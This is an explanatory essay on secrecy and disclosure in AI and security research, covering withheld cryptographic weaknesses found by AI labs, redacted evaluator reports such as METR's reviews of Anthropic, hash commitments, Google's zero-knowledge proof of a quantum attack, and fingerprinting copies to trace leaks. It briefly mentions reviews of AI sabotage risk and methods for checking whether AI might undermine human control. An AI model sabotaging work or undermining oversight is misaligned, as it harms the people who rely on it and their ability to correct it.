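In Britain's confirmation, Whitehouse said that the discovery was new and concerned algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* (2026). He also said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that the country's existing targets of 2031 and 2035 were sufficient. Britain, which had also seen some of the evidence, was therefore telling companies to move quickly but keep their existing plans. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish migrating their own systems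 sooner, in the first half of 2027.

The NSA had reportedly tried to restrict the research itself before the rumours began. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, drawing on the Financial Times, describes a request to pause such work and continue it only in tightly defined teams coordinating closely with the agency. The New York Times reported a request to suspend it, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. In their statement, the companies defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities and describe it in the present tense, which fits a restricted programme better than a complete halt.

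In 1981, an academic panel convened at the NSA's urging set a precedent by recommending that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The scheme applied only to finished papers. Restricting the research itself to approved teams is a stronger measure because it also limits who can make further discoveries.

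Bitcoin's price fell sharply in early December. Its signatures depend on elliptic curve cryptography, another widely used family of algorithms, and holders had no official statement about whether the weaknesses affected it. The fall is more evidence of uncertainty than of broken cryptography, since traders knew no more about the mathematics than anyone else outside the small group that had been briefed.

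### Should the labs name the algorithms?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the official communications on the evening of 2 December and wanted to know which algorithms were affected. That information also matters to people who run large systems. A hospital with thousands of devices must decide which to replace first, but the phrase "some cryptographic systems currently in use" could describe nearly all of them.

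Vagueness also made it easier for people to confuse the two findings. In The Block, Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency firms, offered two explanations for the NSA's warning: either a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack current algorithms, or the agency was worried about the lattice result. These explanations imply opposite actions, because anyone who believed the second might put off adopting lattice-based standards, which are a large part of the remedy for the weaknesses the NSA was actually warning about.

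The argument against naming an algorithm is that it would tell attackers where to look. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and AI has made it worse by lowering the cost of the search. Anthropic estimates that finding the HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at its own prices. A government that knew a similar search of a particular algorithm would succeed could easily afford to run it many times.

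But some information came out despite the official silence. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that he could not yet give precise details. Gongora recounts in *Digital security* that when another user then asked what was affected, Prince replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography". On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. These statements don't establish what the labs found, but people who followed the right accounts had better guidance than a hospital administrator who read only the official notices. A plain official list of the algorithm families to replace first would have given attackers little that they couldn't already guess. The case for silence is stronger if the weakness affects only a narrow variant, because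 naming it would then give attackers a much better clue.

The dispute is also about whether labs should look for such weaknesses at all. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports caution in disclosing attacks on deployed systems but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The labs cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement and added that early discovery gives defenders time to act. Defenders can use that time only if they are told enough. The labs could reasonably say that the December warnings told them enough, since the recommended action is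 the same whatever the details.

Goldwasser's argument also relies on independent scrutiny, which the withheld findings have not publicly received. The review group has urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort each attempt took. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had argued on 20 November that labs should publish failed attacks because uncertainty could push people to abandon sound algorithms. Many failed attacks would be fairly safe to release, though a conspicuous gap in the list could show which attack succeeded.

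In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) puts more of the blame on the audience. Knodel wishes commentators had waited for the lattice disclosure instead of speculating, and notes the irony that a group formed to give calm advice became a source of alarm. On this view, responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing until the assessment is ready. This is good advice for journalists and anyone with a large following, but it is harder to follow when nobody has said that an assessment is coming, or when. If the review group had opened its website with a date for the assessment and one line on what was not at risk, it would have been reasonable to ask a bank's security team to wait.

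James Lyne, who heads the security training organisation SANS Institute, thought the second disclosure showed how the process should work, with companies telling governments privately and agencies choosing their words carefully. He still wished the labs had refuted the wilder rumours sooner. The agencies gave practical advice before revealing anything an attacker could easily use. But the labs and governments have announced no date or milestone for ending the secrecy, whereas software maintainers know on the first day when the details will come out. If the labs and governments wait for Britain's migration to finish, the methods will stay secret until 2035, unless another laboratory finds and publishes them first.

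### Holding papers back for a fixed time

An embargo is a simpler form of delay, in which an organisation postpones publication for a set period. The organisation does not have to keep a list of approved outsiders or judge when the danger has passed.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing Google's 2017 transformer work today. Staff also said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocks security research and said it publishes such work under a responsible disclosure policy.

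*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, six months of better methods is roughly equivalent to having 1.7 times as much computing power (2^(6/8)). That figure covers everything the field learns in six months, so one delayed paper would usually be worth far less. Even that smaller advantage could matter to a company about to launch a product.

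An embargo does little for safety unless someone uses the time. During the 90 days that Project Zero allows, a maintainer is writing a fix. If a developer tells nobody outside about a dangerous finding for six months, the public is no better prepared at the end, and the developer has kept its lead. An embargo could improve safety and still preserve that lead if the developer gave the paper to affected companies or independent safety researchers on the first day.

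Little has emerged about Google DeepMind's rule since 2025. The company does not appear to have published the rule's text, a definition of "strategic" or a count of the papers it has delayed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company is delaying an unpublished result for six months or never intends to release it.

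## Redacted reports and proofs of what is withheld

A shortened report can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate, because readers don't know what the missing passages say. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, and said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

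The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have made that argument.

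### Who makes the cuts and who can object

An outside evaluator studying a developer typically drafts a full report, and the developer marks passages it wants removed, on grounds such as trade secrets or customers' privacy. The evaluator can accept a cut, offer vaguer wording or object. If they still disagree, their contract determines who makes the final decision.

The US Freedom of Information Act sets a stricter standard for government records. Officials who release a censored record must normally show how much they removed and which legal exemption they relied on. Anyone who objects can sue, and the judge may read the uncut record in private. An AI evaluator has no such judge to turn to, so it matters a great deal whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing.

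METR has given readers varying detail about what its public reports leave out. After its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed the omissions in an online comment: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none had affected the conclusions. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disclosed that it had read five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four companies, has a one-sentence statement that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to the conclusions. Readers can use Sato's list to judge the omissions for themselves, but they can rely on the one-sentence statement only if they trust METR's judgement of what is important.

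Redaction can also fail for technical reasons. In January 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, put black boxes over parts of a court filing but left the text underneath, and reporters copied it. Deleting the words prevents this, but if the gap keeps its original length, a reader can still check whether a guessed name would fit.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

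METR's November 2026 study of the pace of research at Anthropic was much more heavily redacted. Its main finding was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The report opens with that disclosure. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. A table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without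 revealing the redacted material.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot see the reasoning behind one of the study's most consequential conclusions.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the cuts, which was that the details could help other developers go faster. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. One competent reader could have reported clear evidence reliably, but other experts might well have drawn different conclusions from this evidence, and the cuts prevent them from examining it.

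Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a more general objection that September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that talk of outside groups "verifying" and "auditing" developers is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, people can't develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement.

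### Terms for evaluators inside the companies

The METR study was separate from Anthropic's scheme for embedded evaluators and began well before it, according to Sam McCandlish's post in ETV Bharat. Anthropic announced the scheme in October 2026, with narrower rights to redact. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
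| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees are in the third tier. They cannot access model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as examples of what Anthropic may redact. Anthropic removed material from the November study out of concern that it would help rivals go faster, and these examples would not obviously cover all of it. A future study of the same subject would show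 how narrowly Anthropic interprets its new terms.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. A careless sentence could do more harm on this subject than on any other, so there is a case for requiring Anthropic's approval before publication. That requirement also allows Anthropic to block an unfavourable review. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards.

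OpenAI announced its own terms in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Confidentiality looks like a broader ground for redaction than Anthropic's examples. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerns a model people are already using.

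Reuters reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be necessary for judging a model's risks, and a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this had led to disputes and redactions. Critics add that the companies choose their own reviewers. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to challenge a redaction, even with a contractual right to do so. METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that they be open about limits on access as well as redactions.

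### Redaction rules in law

California, New York and the European Union have each written rules for what a developer may leave out of a published safety document. The table shows New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025.

| Rule | Permitted grounds for a cut | What the public learns | What happens to the full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
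| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with the law | The character of the cut and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | The developer keeps it for five years |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025 text) | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, or information that the law restricts | The redacted safety protocol | State officials may see it on request, minus only what federal law requires the developer to remove |
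| EU, code of practice for general-purpose AI | Protecting safety and security measures, or sensitive commercial information | A summary, where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The EU's AI Office receives it, minus only what national security law requires the developer to remove |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show they comply with the AI Act.

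California's rule is the best of the three for ordinary readers because they at least learn why something is missing. The EU code and the original New York text instead relied on officials who could compare the public version with the full one. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should rule out redactions that reverse a document's meaning. None of this would have restored the evidence missing from METR's study, since SB 53's redaction clause covers documents developers themselves publish to comply with the law.

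### Committing to a hidden text

A duty to keep the full text helps only if nobody alters the text. A hash commitment lets outsiders check this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, such as the 64 hexadecimal digits that the common function SHA-256 produces. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same output, or work backwards from the output to an unknown file.

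To commit to a message m, a developer picks a long random number r, keeps m and r secret, and publishes c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function. Suppose that on 3 March a developer finds that version 4.2 of a web server crashes when someone enters an empty password. It writes this down as m, picks 128 random bits as r, and publishes c. In June, once users have installed a fix, the developer publishes m and r. Anyone can then compute H(m, r) and compare the result with c. If the developer had changed "4.2" to "4.1" in m, the two would not match.

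The random number r prevents outsiders from recovering a short message by guessing. If the developer had hashed only a severity rating, an outsider could have hashed "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" and seen which one matched. With 128 random bits, the outsider would have to test up to 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) values of r for each word. Charles Hoskinson's hash of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper presumably lacked such a number, since someone recovered the title overnight.

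A match shows that the developer had chosen this exact text by the time c appeared. It doesn't show that the text is true or that the developer found the flaw itself. A dishonest developer could also commit to both "our model passed" and "our model failed" and later open whichever suited it. Numbering the commitments and setting a date for opening each one would make this trick easier to spot.

Anthropic used commitments in April 2026 for software flaws found by its Claude Mythos Preview model. Many of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so the company published hashes of its documents about them and promised to release the documents once the disclosure process was complete. Until then, readers could not judge from a hash how serious a flaw was. The same method would suit redacted evaluations. An evaluator could publish a separate hash for each removed passage, and the developer could release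 each passage when it was no longer sensitive.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Readers of a commitment must wait until someone opens it, but a zero-knowledge proof can convince a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing why (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend shows you one in each hand, puts both behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

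Practical versions of these proofs replace the conversation with a file that anyone can check, but they only work for claims that a computer can test. A computer can't test METR's judgement that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, because that judgement depends on weighing ambiguous evidence. A proof about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding would be more feasible, but it would normally have to name the broken algorithm.

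In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a more efficient attack on elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. The attack needs a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the machine would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of quantum memory. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. Once prepared, the machine could work out a private key in about nine minutes.

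Google's team had previously published such attacks in full. This time it withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer, because it feared attackers would use them. It still wanted people to believe its estimates, since anyone who overestimated the resources an attack requires might put off replacing vulnerable systems. An unsupported claim could also itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company consulted the US government before publishing.

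The proof covers one component of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve used by Bitcoin. Google proved that it had a version needing at most 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a type of operation that largely determines how long the attack takes. The full attack performs this addition 28 times, each time with table lookups that use another 3 × 2^16 (196,608) gates. The total is about 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Google announced. A second version uses more qubits and fewer gates.

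To produce the proof, Google wrote a public program that takes the secret circuit as input. The program runs the circuit on 9,024 test cases, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates. Google ran it inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its private input. The program derives the test cases from the circuit itself, so Google could not pick easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^-130. The chance has to be this small because a cheater could keep making small changes to a bad circuit to get new test cases until one set passed.

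The program also publishes a SHA-256 hash of each circuit, which commits Google to that circuit. The circuits stayed the same between the first and second versions of the paper, but the hashes changed because Babbush and colleagues switched from hashing the program's internal copy of each circuit to hashing the original file. Anyone who publishes a commitment therefore needs to specify exactly what they hashed.

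### How Google's secrecy failed

A security firm showed within about two weeks that outsiders could forge Google's proof, but nobody matched the hidden circuits for two months. *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article by Bischoff, simplifies these events when it says that Google's secrecy backfired and the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

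Trail of Bits published the forgery on 17 April in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The firm had found two bugs in Google's public program. The program did not check that each instruction in the circuit was valid, so a specially chosen invalid code could perform a Toffoli operation without adding to the count. It also did not check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits, which let the firm erase information in a way that no real quantum circuit can. Google's original software accepted the forged proof that the resulting circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit performed almost six million Toffoli operations.

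This did not reveal Google's circuits or affect its scientific claims, and Google fixed the bugs. But before the fix, someone malicious could have "proved" an attack that did not exist and caused the kind of panic that Google had hoped to avoid. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. A large enough quantum computer could also forge proofs in the system Google used, because that system relies on elliptic curves.

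The secret, which Google's team had not expected to last the year, came out on 1 June. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a full design with code that needed about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, explained the same day how this was possible. The most resource-intensive step in adding points is a multiplication. Four months before the announcement, Google's team had described a way to multiply using less memory in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. According to Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the method.

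Soon afterwards, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an account of an open competition to improve such circuits, reported one with fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than either of Google's published limits.

| Circuit for one addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Design public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, fewest qubits (March) | At most 1,175 | At most 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates (March) | At most 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | No |
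| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits (June) | 1,192 | About 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates (June) | 1,446 | About 1.9 million | Yes |
| *ECDSA.Fail* (September) | 1,162 | About 1.7 million | Yes |

The comparison is approximate because the teams count resources differently. Google's figures are also upper limits, and *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know the actual resource counts. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly how much they have improved on Google's work.

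Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly, and gives three reasons why such proofs are a poor way to share research. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, which matters in a field as small as quantum computing. Knowing that a solution exists can also help someone find it. Finally, the proof identifies people who know the secret, and a violent attacker could force them to reveal it. The first two reasons fit what happened after March, although the earlier multiplication paper probably helped too.

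Two months of secrecy did little to help defenders, since replacing the vulnerable cryptography will take years and no existing machine could have run the attack. The zero-knowledge proof was more useful as a warning, because it let sceptics check Google's numbers before anyone else had a comparable design. Such a proof would make more sense for a flaw that vendors can repair within weeks, provided that the finder hasn't already published the main idea.

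## Marking copies to trace a leak

If an organisation sends a full report to 20 people and the text later leaks, its access log lists 20 suspects. The organisation can narrow the list by sending each person a fingerprinted copy, which has small alterations unique to that recipient. The alterations in a leaked text then point to the person who received that copy. Intelligence agencies have long made such copies by hand. Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games* gave the method its popular name, the canary trap.

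Elections Alberta, which runs the Canadian province's elections, gives political parties copies of the voter list and plants fake names in each one. In April 2026 an anonymous tip led its investigators to a database published by the Centurion Project, a separatist group. According to Global News, they matched the fake names in it to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had received in 2025. The agency began looking into the matter on 27 April and publicly named the party's copy three days later, in *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026).

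A better-known case is much less certain. In 2008 a Tesla employee apologised for sending a blog a letter about the company's finances. Elon Musk later said that Tesla had caught the leaker by sending everyone an apparently identical email with either one or two spaces between sentences. But The Intercept (2022) points out that a 2015 biography gives a different account, in which Musk retyped and printed the leaked letter. Another Tesla trap from that period reportedly failed because the company's general counsel forwarded his own copy to the staff, which gave them all a version they could leak without being identified.

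Fake names are harmless in a voter list, but a false number in a technical report could ruin a colleague's experiment. It is safer for a developer to mark each copy by varying details that don't affect the meaning, such as writing "about half" in one copy and "roughly half" in another, or changing the order of two examples.

### Eight marks for 256 readers

A place in the text with two acceptable wordings works like a binary digit. One such place distinguishes two readers, two distinguish four, and eight distinguish 2^8, or 256. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2013) explains that tracing one leaker among n readers takes about log₂ n places.

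This fails if two readers compare copies. Suppose one has the pattern ABBABAAB and the other has AABBBBAB. Their copies differ at the second, fourth and sixth places, and they can choose either wording at each. That gives them eight possible versions, two of which are their own. If all 256 patterns are in use, the other six belong to innocent colleagues, and the pair can frame any one of them. Readers with AAAAAAAA and BBBBBBBB could frame anyone else on the list, because their copies differ at every place.

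Leaving most patterns unused protects innocent readers from chance matches. Twenty places give 1,048,576 patterns, and if only 256 are in use, a random pattern has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching a reader's. But when colluders produce a pattern that matches nobody, the organisation still doesn't know who they are.

### Codes that withstand collusion

Boneh and Shaw addressed this problem in the 1990s in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*. Work on fingerprinting codes usually relies on the "marking assumption" that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, because they can't find the marks where their copies agree. Even under this assumption, no code of fixed length can identify one of two or more colluders with certainty, so designers have to accept a small chance of accusing the wrong person.

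The number of marked places in Boneh and Shaw's code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019). In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003), Tardos reduced this growth to the square of the number of colluders and proved that no code could improve on it by more than a constant factor.

Tardos's code assigns the wordings at random. For each place, the organisation secretly picks a probability, usually close to 0 or 1, that a reader will get wording B, and then draws each reader's wording separately. When a leaked copy turns up, the organisation scores every reader by how closely their copy matches it and accuses anyone above a threshold. A match on a rare wording raises the score much more than a match on a common one.

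Suppose p is 0.1 at one place and the leaked copy has B there. Under a later version of the scoring, a reader with B gains √(0.9/0.1), or 3 points, and a reader with A loses a third of a point. An innocent reader's wording had no influence on the leak, so their expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓, which is zero. The colluders supplied all the wordings in the leaked copy, so their combined score tends to rise with each additional place.

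The number of places needed to resist c colluders is

m = K × c² × ln(1/ε)

where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent reader and K is a constant that depends on the design and the proof. Tardos's original constant was 100, with the logarithm rounded up, according to Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*. For three colluders and an error rate of one in a thousand, ln(1,000) is about 6.91, which rounds up to 7. The report therefore needs 100 × 9 × 7, or 6,300, marked places.

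Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, proved that a constant of 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more colluders, which reduces the total to 1,480. They also showed that the constant falls to about 4.93 for very large groups, but this does not apply to three people. The original figure of 6,300 is slightly doubtful for three colluders because Škorić and colleagues say that Tardos's proof requires at least seven, whereas Laarhoven and de Weger say that it works for two or more.

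If each innocent reader has a one in a thousand chance of being accused, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person among 256 readers could be more than 20 percent. To keep the chance for the whole group at one in a thousand, the organisation must replace 1/ε with n/ε, where n is the number of readers and ε is now the chance of accusing at least one innocent reader.

| Code, for three colluders | Places for a 1 in 1,000 error per innocent reader | Places for a 1 in 1,000 error across 256 readers |
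| --- | --- | --- |
| Tardos, constant of 100 | 6,300 | 11,700 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, constant of 23.79 | 1,480 | 2,667 |

With 2,667 places, an innocent reader's score would usually fall within about 100 points of zero, and the threshold for accusing someone would be about 300. Planning for six colluders instead of three would quadruple the number of places. Tightening the error rate for each reader from one in a thousand to one in a million would only double it.

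A code designed for small groups can be much shorter. Nuida (2010), in *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates*, argues that people who share secret documents within a company would find it hard to recruit many colluders discreetly. Nuida's code handles up to three. It first scores each reader, much as Tardos's does. If nobody stands out, it lists every trio of readers whose combined copies could have produced the leaked text, and looks for people who keep appearing in those trios. For a million readers and an error rate of one in a thousand, it needs 349 places, compared with 877 for the best earlier code. For 256 readers, Nuida's formula gives about 175 places. The code's error rate includes the chance of failing to catch anyone.

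### Does a report have room for the marks?

A 20-page report has roughly 10,000 words. Nuida's 175 places would mean one for every 57 words, which is laborious but possible. The 1,480 places would require an alternative every seven words, and the 11,700 would outnumber the words. Equations, computer code and tables of results have few harmless alternatives, so the surrounding prose would need even more of them. Film distributors face a similar limit. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of a typical system at about seven binary marks per minute of video, or 840 for a two-hour film.

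The leaker may also release only part of the report. A 200-word extract would contain three or four of Nuida's 175 places. Even if the leaker acted alone, three marks would narrow 256 readers to about 32. In Clancy's novel, the hero solves this problem by writing lurid summary paragraphs, hoping a reporter will quote them word for word.

Spacing and invisible characters can hold hundreds more marks without changing any words. Some invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but they disappear when someone retypes the text or photographs the screen.

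### Rewriting by a language model

Someone who asks a language model to rewrite a report can destroy many of its marks without an accomplice. The model may replace words with synonyms, join sentences and standardise the spacing, even in places where several readers' copies agree. This violates the marking assumption, on which the mathematical guarantees depend.

According to *The Blob* (2020), if colluders can blank out a fraction e of the marks on which their copies agree, a Tardos-style code must be longer by a factor of 1/(1 − e)². If they blank out half the marks, the code needs four times as many, and if they blank out nine-tenths, it needs 100 times as many. At that rate, a 10,000-word report would need more than 260,000 marked places instead of 2,667. A rewrite can be worse than this, because it may turn wording A into wording B and so produce false evidence as well as gaps.

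Research on statistical watermarks in AI-generated text has found that paraphrasing generally weakens them but does not always remove them, and that reliable detection then requires a longer passage. These watermarks spread a faint signal over many word choices, so the results apply only loosely to a report with a few dozen hand-made alternatives.

Marks in the content of a report should survive paraphrasing better than marks in its wording. One reader's copy might illustrate a point with a real test on chemistry questions and another's with a real test on biology questions, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the example. A report might have room for a dozen such choices, which is enough to identify a lone leaker among 256 readers but far too few if readers collude. A leaker can also ask the model for a summary instead of a paraphrase, which may leave the examples out.

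### Tags, logs and expiring copies

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine marking with controls on the files. At level 3 of RAND's scheme, a company watermarks and tracks documents, and tags each sensitive file with its compartment, sensitivity and handling rules. The operating system reads the tag and can, for example, block someone from saving the file to an unauthorised folder or syncing it to an outside cloud service. The company also restricts screenshots and copying to the clipboard.

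Level 4 adds expiring copies, canary traps, and "file tainting", in which the operating system passes a file's tag on to anything people make from it. In RAND's example, this includes the documents Dr Chen bases on her summary.

| Control | RAND level | What it can stop or show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document tracking | 3 | Shows who opened the report and when | What a reader did with it afterwards |
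| File tags | 3 | Stop a reader saving or syncing the file to a forbidden place | A photograph of the screen |
| File tainting | 4 | Stops a reader exporting restricted text in a new file | Text that someone retypes on another device |
| Expiring copies | 4 | Leave fewer old copies for a later intruder to find | Anything a reader copied before the expiry date |
| Canary traps | 4 | Point to the recipient of a leaked copy | A paraphrase, or a leak that never resurfaces |

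These controls can catch some leaks that the others miss. A phone photograph defeats the tags but preserves the wording, so a canary trap may still identify the copy. A leaker who wants an outside AI service to rewrite the report must first send it the text, and the tags may block the upload. None of the controls stops an engineer from remembering a compact training method and explaining it to a friend.

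File tainting also makes work harder for honest staff. If a program opens one restricted file, a cautious system has to restrict everything the program writes afterwards, even if none of the contents carried over. Over time, more of the company's ordinary documents get tagged, and staff need someone to review them and remove the tags.

### Deterrence and false accusations

Boneh and Shaw saw deterrence as a purpose of fingerprinting, since people are less likely to leak a copy that can identify them. It should most deter an employee who wants to keep their job and is considering forwarding a report to a journalist. It should have less effect on someone who is about to leave or who is willing to accept the consequences of exposing wrongdoing, and it does not stop a loyal employee from talking carelessly.

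Marking copies is also weak against espionage, because the developer can't trace a copy it never sees. A rival that secretly adopts a stolen training method publishes no text to check. Tracing therefore works best against leaks to the press and the public, which often aren't the leaks a developer fears most.

Tracing a leak does not undo it. In Alberta, a court order took the voter database offline and temporarily banned further sharing. Elections Alberta still had to demand the names of everyone who had received the list or had access to it, according to its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer*.

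A match also shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. Culture Alberta's *Calls for class action lawsuit grow after massive Alberta voter data leak* reports that the agency's lawyer told the court the agency was still trying to find out whether someone had deliberately handed over the party's list or had left it on a desk for someone else to pick up. At an AI developer, an intruder might have taken over the recipient's account, or a clerk might have sent two people each other's copies.

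The organisation itself is another possible source of error, because it normally holds every version. A recipient's version leaked from the organisation's own office looks the same as one the recipient leaked, so a dishonest manager could frame an employee. Asymmetric fingerprinting addresses this with a cryptographic exchange that gives the recipient a marked copy the organisation does not fully know. Earlier schemes had to transmit far more data than the file contained, but *Communication optimal Tardos based asymmetric fingerprinting* describes one whose overhead becomes negligible for large files.

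As a simpler precaution, the company could give an outsider a hash commitment to its list of readers and patterns before sending the copies. An accused employee could then check that nobody had changed the list later, though this would not rule out a leak from the sender's office. To contest the match, the employee or an independent expert would also need to see the marks. Anyone who sees them learns what to look for in the next report, so the company would have to choose new kinds of marks each time it proved a case.

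## What digital copying does to access controls

Fingerprinting a copy helps only after someone has leaked it, and computers have made leaking much easier. When secret reports existed only on paper, security offices numbered each copy, locked it in a safe and made every reader sign for it. An inspector could count the copies and, if one was missing, check the register to see who had last signed for it. If the office recovered the copy before anyone duplicated it, the leak ended.

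Photocopiers weakened that system, but copying was still slow. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, began taking a secret history of the Vietnam War out of the office and photocopying it at night. The history, later known as the Pentagon Papers, was about 7,000 pages long, and copying it took months.

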